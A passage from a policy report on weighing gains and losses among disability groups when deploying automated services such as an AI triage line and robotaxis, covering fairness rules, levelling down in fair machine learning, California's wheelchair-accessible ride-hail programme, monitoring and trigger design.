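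**Worst-off group first.** John Rawls argued that inequalities in a society's basic institutions should work to the greatest benefit of its least advantaged members. People at the bottom have the least reason to accept a sacrifice for people above them. Under this rule, the health service in the triage example would have to reject even the text channel, because paying for it takes just under four days of health from each person with a speech impairment. Blind people would forgo 1,140 QALYs to spare the worst-off group a loss of ten. Atkinson's formula gives the same result only if e is above 50. The health service could avoid this result by exempting the worst-off group from the cost, but it can rarely control which patients lose care when it moves money.

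**No group made worse off.** This rule allows only changes that harm no group, which everyone has a reason to accept. Applied strictly, it blocks almost anything paid for from a fixed health budget, since the money has to come from somebody's care. If the health service counts only the telephone line's direct effects, a line with a text channel passes and a voice-only line fails, which is probably closer to what supporters of the rule intend. A more serious objection is that the rule protects whatever came first, which here is a form that blind people find hard to use. If the line with its text channel had come first, the same rule would have stopped anyone from replacing it with the form.

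T. M. Scanlon's approach compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, and favors the option whose strongest objection is smallest. A person with a speech impairment can object to losing 0.603 QALYs with voice only, and a blind person can object to missing a gain of 0.197 with the form. No one's objection to the text channel exceeds 0.010, so this approach favors it by a wide margin. This matches the common belief that tiny benefits to many people don't justify a grave loss to one.

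Because the rule ignores how many people are affected, it can cause a large net loss of health. It would still require the text channel if the whole service cost £390 million, which would take 19,500 QALYs from other care to produce 1,200. The small complaints are also averages. Most patients lose nothing when a budget shrinks, but a few may lose years of life because an operation comes too late. If the rule compared actual losses instead of expected ones, their complaints could be as strong as anyone's.

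**Compensation.** Economists often use the Kaldor–Hicks test, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do so. Both versions of the line pass, and the voice-only version has the larger surplus. The usual defence of the test is that people who lose from one decision will gain from others. This is hard to believe for people with severe speech impairments, who may lose each time another organisation replaces a counter or a form with a voice system.

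The operator could answer that objection by actually paying compensation. At £20,000 per QALY, each person with a speech impairment would receive £12,000 for the direct loss, or £12 million in total. The text channel would prevent the loss and costs £14 million. If fair compensation were more than about £23,300 per QALY, paying it would cost more than providing the text channel. Payment also wouldn't help people describe their symptoms, and disability law may require access whether or not the operator offers payment.

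### Levelling down

A rule that requires only equal results has a different flaw. An operator can satisfy it by levelling down (making the better-served group worse off), as in the ticket-machine redesign that narrowed the gap between groups without helping anyone.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many methods for making software fair reduce the gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. Its example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Developers can first relabel some doubtful Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further relabelling would make the software too inaccurate, they can close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. This leaves more white patients'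 cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

Developers seldom intend to make the better-served group's results worse. Most fairness measures require two groups' rates to match but do not specify the level. A developer who wants equal rates with the least loss of accuracy will change the software's least certain predictions in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the worse-served group's results improved and the better-served group's got worse. Standard reports show only the gap between the groups, so readers can't see that one group's results declined.

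The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain advertisements. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

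Strict egalitarians can reply that equality has value in itself, even when nobody is better off for it. Few people accept this when lives are at stake. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) gives the example of ten people who have 40 units of food between them and each need five to survive. If they share the food equally, each gets four units and everyone dies, but giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight.

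Better defences of levelling down appeal to its effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a college may have to cut a lavish men's sports budget to fund women's teams, because money is limited. They also describe how Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Supporters of same-sex marriage saw this temporary loss for everyone as pressure for reform. By contrast, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, which was formally equal treatment but expressed contempt for Black residents.

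Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group, such as the share of cancers the software must catch, instead of requiring equal rates. Developers then gain nothing by worsening the results of a group that is doing well. In a test on income data, the worse-served group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together, but accuracy fell considerably.

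A minimum does not fully prevent levelling down, because a group well above it can lose a lot without falling below it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) prevents this by combining equality with a separate baseline for each group, below which its results may not fall. Levelling down is harder to avoid when resources are scarce. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes needless levelling down from levelling down forced by limited resources. If a hospital can scan only 1,000 people, offering more scans to one group means offering fewer to another.

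Keeping robotaxis out of a city until they have ramps is levelling down if it denies blind people rides without helping wheelchair users, which would happen if the operator simply took its cars to another city. If the delay makes the operator pay for ramp vans, or keeps enough customers in the taxi trade for accessible cabs to survive, wheelchair users benefit, though blind people still go without the rides.

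## Setting conditions on deployment and monitoring them

A city can make its permission for robotaxis depend on what the operator does for wheelchair users. Blind passengers then get rides, and the operator has a reason to pay for wheelchair-accessible vans. This works only if the condition measures something wheelchair users need and somebody checks that the operator meets it. California has tested such a condition on ride-hail companies since 2019.

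### Five possible decisions

| Decision | Finding that supports it |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Tests large enough to detect a serious loss found none in any group |
| Deploy with a funded fallback channel | One group cannot use the service, but another channel can serve its members at a cost somebody will pay |
| Deploy only where the excluded group keeps its old service | The main danger is that the new service will take customers or money from the old one |
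| Delay | A particular repair or test would probably change the result, and it has a completion date |
| Refuse | A group faces a serious loss that no repair or fallback would prevent, or the law forbids the service |

Protecting an old service is harder than funding a fallback, because the operator of the new service often doesn't run the old one. A robotaxi permit could, for example, bar the fleet from growing whenever wheelchair-accessible taxi trips fell more than 10% below their pre-launch level, which would give the operator a reason to help keep those taxis on the road. Protection is easier for a clinic that installs a check-in kiosk, because it runs its own reception desk and can keep the desk open until the kiosk works for everyone.

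Delaying a deployment withholds its benefits from the group that would gain. In the imaginary town of 1,000 disabled residents, a new transport service gave 600 people two more trips a week each, while 200 people lost three each. Suppose that waiting six months would let the operator buy enough vans to prevent that loss. Over those 26 weeks, the 600 would miss 31,200 trips and the 200 would keep 15,600. The repaired service would then provide 600 more trips a week than the unrepaired one, so the total number of trips would catch up with that of an on-time launch a year after the original launch date. Even so, each of the 600 would have gone without 52 trips. If the operator could hire vans with drivers straight away, it could launch on time and prevent both groups' losses.

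A delay with no van order behind it would cost the 600 just as much, and would only postpone the loss to the 200.

### How California's Access for All programme works

California's TNC Access for All Act of 2018 led to a ten-cent fee on every ride-hail trip, starting in July 2019. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) accounts for the money county by county. A company that qualifies can subtract, or "offset", what it spends on wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) from the fees it owes for the same county and quarter. Otherwise, the fees go into a fund for other providers, such as taxi firms and local transport agencies.

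CPUC's *TNC Access for All Advice Letter 37A Disposition* (2026) sets out what a company must achieve. Enough of its completed WAV trips must arrive within each of two time limits. It must complete a minimum share of requests, and it must complete more trips than in the previous quarter or the same quarter a year earlier. The required percentages rise each quarter after a company's first claim in a county, and reach these levels in the eighth:

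| Counties | 75% of completed trips arrive within | 90% of completed trips arrive within | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 75% |
| Los Angeles and 17 others | 25 minutes | 50 minutes | 70% |
| The other 39 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 60% |

The time limits apply only to completed trips, so these standards are looser than they look. In San Francisco, a company needs to complete 75% of requests and get a van to the passenger within 15 minutes on 75% of those trips, which is about 56% of all requests. In the 39 counties with the loosest standards, it can qualify by reaching 45% of passengers within half an hour.

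A company can also earn a year's exemption in a county, which lets it keep the fees without making quarterly claims. To do so, it must qualify for offsets in four consecutive quarters, with 80% of completed trips inside the shorter time limit. Under earlier rules, Uber won exemptions in Contra Costa, Orange and Riverside counties for the year from October 2020. The commission's records conflict on later exemptions. CPUC's *Advice Letter Status*, a log of claims, lists one for San Mateo from April 2024, but Jew, Thoron and Huneycutt (2025) wrote in *2024 Annual Benchmark Report* that no company had qualified under the current rules.

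Three disability organisations objected to leaving out uncompleted trips, because the act refers to response times for 80% of trips "requested". Streetsblog California's *The Controversy Over How to Regulate Wheelchair Service by Uber and Lyft* (2022) explained that if a company completes 75% of requests, and 80% of those are on time, only 60% of passengers get a prompt ride. San Francisco's transport agencies supported the organisations, and Uber supported the commission.

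The commission rejected the objection in June 2022. It said the organisations had raised the point too late, that a van that never arrives has no response time, and that missed rides already count in the completion test. The argument about response times is weak because an evaluator can treat a ride that never came as a wait longer than any limit, and then calculate the share of all requests served within 15 minutes.

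### Did service improve, or did companies merely qualify?

In the programme's first quarter, only 19% of requests for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle ended in a ride. Jew and colleagues report that the share peaked at 76% in 2022 and averaged 60% in the year to June 2024, compared with 96% for other ride-hail trips. The share of requests that no driver accepted fell from 63% to 14%.

Completed trips rose from 37,879 to 91,056 in one year, but some of that increase may come from fuller reporting. Until mid-2023, companies had to report only on the counties and quarters for which they made claims, and Uber reported nothing for the first quarter of 2023.

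The evidence from San Francisco is better because it compares the same company in the same county. According to SFMTA's *2.3 Accessible Emerging Private Passenger Services*, Uber completed 1,559 of 2,344 requests there in the third quarter of 2022, or 67%. In the second quarter of 2026, it completed 5,218 trips, or 79% of requests, according to Uber's *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026). The vehicle arrived within 15 minutes for about 79% of those trips, so roughly 62% of all requests led to a ride that quickly.

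Waiting times improved less consistently. In San Francisco, wheelchair users waited 11 minutes longer than other passengers in 2019 and eight minutes longer in 2022. In Los Angeles, the difference grew from 12 minutes to 15.

Companies can choose where to claim offsets, and Uber went from claiming them in 13 counties in the first quarter of 2021 to only two in the second quarter of 2026. Los Angeles, which has about a quarter of Californians who have difficulty walking, accounted for $1.5 million of the offsets that the CPUC approved for Uber in the third quarter of 2024. A year later, Uber made no claim there. It may have cut its service or only missed a standard, but either would be bad for wheelchair users in Los Angeles.

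Missing a standard costs a company money. In *Advice Letter No. WAV-028A* (2025), Lyft withdrew a claim for Los Angeles because it had completed too few requests in the first quarter of 2025. The penalty was brief, since the CPUC approved $841,026 for Lyft in Los Angeles the next quarter in its *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2025).

Some early claims contained impossible data. In SFMTA's *Protest to Lyft Advice Letter 7, Q1 of 2021* (2021), San Francisco's agencies pointed out that Lyft's figures showed drivers accepting trips before passengers requested them. Lyft was asking for $938 per completed trip in the city, and its costs included $127,400 for "vehicle consulting" from the car-rental company Hertz. The commission approved a revised claim in 2022.

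On balance, service improved in San Francisco, and probably in other places where companies kept making claims. It is less certain how much of the improvement the programme caused. The fee began in every county at once, so there was no county without it to compare against, and the pandemic disrupted supply and demand. Uber says it could not invest as much without the offsets. It has an interest in saying so, but Jew and colleagues also found no significant service in counties where companies made no claim.

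The rides are expensive. In the year to June 2024, each completed trip cost the programme about $158, equal to the fees from nearly 1,600 ordinary trips. American transit agencies spent an average of $53.50 per trip on bookable services such as paratransit in 2021, though passengers often have to book a day ahead.

Fees that companies don't claim can take years to reach passengers. In the year to June 2024, San Francisco's transport agency received $4 million from the fund but awarded none of it to providers, because it had no dedicated employee to run the programme. The fund also collects least where few people use ride-hailing. In seven rural counties, at least a tenth of residents have difficulty walking, but less than $1,000 was available for all seven combined.

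CPUC's *Decision Closing Proceeding* (January 2026) ended the rulemaking that had produced these standards. The programme continues until January 2032 under a law signed in 2025. The commission said it had dealt with every issue in the proceeding and might open a new proceeding if other issues arose. Nobody filed comments on the proposed closure.

Seamless Bay Area's *California's Access for All program* points out that the programme doesn't cover driverless services such as Waymo, which were not commercially available in 2018. Accessible transport therefore loses ten cents each time a passenger takes a Waymo instead of an Uber.

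### What to monitor

The monitor should have separate figures for wheelchair users and other customers, broken down by area and time of day. The operator can find some way to look better on any measure without improving the service.

| Measure | How an operator could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed requests as a share of all requests | Hide the WAV option when no van is free, so that nobody can request one | Record how often the option was unavailable |
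| Median wait, compared with other users' | Start the clock when a driver accepts, or leave out rides that never came | Start at the first request and count missing rides as the longest waits |
| Price | Match the basic fare but add booking or cancellation fees | Compare the total paid for similar trips |
| Abandoned attempts | Record people who gave up as having changed their minds | Ask a sample of them why they stopped |
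| Complaints per person in the group | Make complaining difficult, or classify complaints vaguely | Let people complain to an outside body |
| Success in unannounced tests of the fallback | Recognise the testers and serve them first | Use ordinary accounts and change the testers often |

Uber points out that passengers often send several requests before they get one ride, which complicates measuring the share of requests completed. If someone gets a ride on the third request, the operator has completed a third of the requests but all of the journeys. The monitor should publish both completion rates and measure the wait from the first request. Otherwise an operator could blame a low completion rate on impatient customers, or report a short wait for someone who had spent an hour making failed requests.

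The monitor should also separate the operator's failures from the passengers', because a single figure for uncompleted trips would make it harder to tell who was at fault. WMATA's *MetroAccess Monthly Operations Report* (2024), on paratransit in the Washington area, counts missed trips separately from customers' no-shows and late cancellations. In July 2024, missed trips were 2.84% of trips delivered, against a target of at most 0.75%, and 89% of pickups were on time, against a target of 92%.

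Complaints are a poor guide to how often a service fails. Uber and Lyft received 4.6 complaints per 1,000 wheelchair-accessible vehicle trips in the year to June 2024, when about 400 of every 1,000 requests ended without a ride. Nearly three quarters of complaints since 2019 were classified as "other", from which a regulator can learn very little. Complaints per person in the group are a better measure than complaints per trip, although a low rate may still mean that nobody expects complaining to help.

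Unannounced tests can reveal problems that the operator's records miss, as they did with Quest's kiosk fix. Testers should include people who need the fallback, and each tester should complete the journey, because a van may arrive with a broken ramp. The tests need to continue, since even 30 successes in a row would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10%.

Monitoring protects people only if a bad result has consequences. California requires companies to submit data on complaints and on the hours when wheelchair-accessible vehicles are available, but has set no minimum standard for either. SFMTA once objected that Lyft had not shown that these vehicles were available overnight. Under the current rules, a company could report very few of them at night and still qualify.

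### A trigger and what follows it

A trigger is a result that obliges someone to act. For example, a permit could require action if wheelchair users' median wait is more than 1.5 times that of other users for two quarters in a row. California's figures for early 2022 show how much stricter this would be than the state's time limits.

| Company and county | Median WAV wait | Median wait for other users | Ratio | California's shorter limit |
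|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, San Francisco | 13 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.6 | 15 minutes |
| Lyft, Los Angeles | 21 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.6 | 25 minutes |
| Uber, Solano | 17 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.7 | 25 minutes |
| Uber, Ventura | 21 minutes | 14 minutes | 1.5 | 25 minutes |

Jew and colleagues give ten such comparisons. The median WAV wait was within California's limit in all ten, but in nine it was more than 1.5 times the wait for other users. The comparisons are rough because the ordinary waits cover a full year, while the WAV waits cover a single quarter.

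Ventura would not have set off the trigger, although its passengers waited eight minutes longer than San Francisco's. A ratio shows whether the operator treats groups equally, but a service that is slow for everybody can still pass. The permit should therefore also set a maximum wait in minutes.

The response could go in steps:

1. After one quarter above the threshold, the operator publishes its waits by hour and area, with a plan to reduce them.
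2. After two, it pays into a fund for other accessible providers and may not add vehicles.
3. After four, the regulator reduces the fleet or reopens the permit.

The operator pays a penalty before its fleet is cut, because a cut would also take rides from blind passengers. The penalty has to be larger than what the operator saves by not providing the required trips. If a WAV trip costs $158 to provide and the penalty for each missing trip is $50, the operator saves money by paying the penalty.

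An operator could avoid a rule about consecutive quarters by improving every other quarter. Counting any two of the last four quarters would prevent that. Low request numbers are harder to deal with. In San Francisco, Lyft completed 13 pre-booked WAV trips in the first quarter of 2025, or 68% of requests, and one more completed trip would have raised the rate by five points. The regulator could combine several quarters or set a minimum number of requests. It should use test rides where requests are few, because people may have stopped asking after bad experiences.

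Slow reporting weakens any trigger. In February 2026, the commission approved Uber's claim for the third quarter of 2025, which had ended four months earlier. At that pace, a rule based on two bad quarters would take effect about ten months after the first bad quarter began. Monthly figures would let the regulator act sooner.

### Whom to consult when disability organisations disagree

The regulator should hear from every group in the assessment, including people who depend on the older service, and should ask each about what it knows best. For example, wheelchair users can judge whether a substitute van is good enough, and blind people can explain what they would lose in another year without driverless taxis. Neither group can give up a claim on the other's behalf. Organisations that represent people with many kinds of disability can help find a compromise, but they may have few members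 with a rare impairment, so the regulator should also interview some of those people directly. If the groups still disagree, the regulator has to decide, and it should publish the objections it rejected along with its reasons.

The group that gains can easily dominate the written record. An operator can ask satisfied customers to write in, but people who cannot use the service have no account and so don't receive the request. Organisations that have worked with the operator, like two of those that supported Waymo in California, may also hear about the permit application early. Eighty letters from blind passengers and two from wheelchair users would therefore not show that the service helps 40 times as many people as it excludes.

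Taking part in a technical proceeding also requires time and staff. Lyft's 2025 filing lists 30 parties to the Access for All proceeding, most of them companies and public agencies. Only three were disability organisations. Anyone who wants to protest against an offset claim has 20 days to study the data and respond. The commission's June 2026 log shows no protests against claims for quarters after March 2021. This may be because the data improved or people were satisfied, or because nobody had time to read the filings.

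A regulator can correct some of this by paying organisations for their work and inviting each group separately. It should sort the submissions by group, note any financial ties to the operator and record which groups did not reply. The parties can agree on practical details. For example, SFMTA (2023) welcomed a consensus among the parties on standards for pre-booked trips in wheelchair-accessible vehicles and on how companies should publicise their services.

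### The decision record

A one-page record lets people outside the organisation see what it decided and hold it to the conditions. Officials have more reason to leave out the entry on accepted losses than any other, but without it a later reviewer cannot tell whether the organisation considered a loss or overlooked it.

The example below assumes that the health service with the AI triage line chose to add the staffed text channel. The consultation, conditions and dates are invented.

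| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Replace the online form with an AI telephone line and a staffed text channel |
| Groups | 6,000 blind people, 1,000 people with severe speech impairments and 93,000 others. People with both impairments still need testing |
| Comparator | The online form, which the health service could have kept |
| Estimated results | Lifetime change per person: +0.190 QALYs for blind people and −0.010 for everyone else. Total: +200 QALYs |
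| Main uncertainty | How often a failed call harms the caller. The estimate assumes that 3% of failures each cost one QALY |
| Options rejected | Keeping the form, because blind people would forgo 1,140 QALYs. Voice only, because each person with a severe speech impairment would lose 0.603 QALYs |
| Losses accepted, and why | 100 fewer QALYs in total than with voice only, and just under four days of health for each of 94,000 people. In return, no group bears a large loss |
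| Consultation | Separate meetings with blind people and people with speech impairments. Unresolved objections attached |
| Conditions | Text staff work the same hours as the telephone line. Testers contact both channels unannounced every month |
| Trigger | Median wait for advice by text exceeds 1.5 times the wait by telephone in any two of four quarters |
| Consequence | The health service adds text staff within 30 days. If the next quarter is no better, it reopens the online form alongside both channels |
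| Review | 1 March 2028, or within a month of any serious harm after a failed contact. The director of patient access is responsible |
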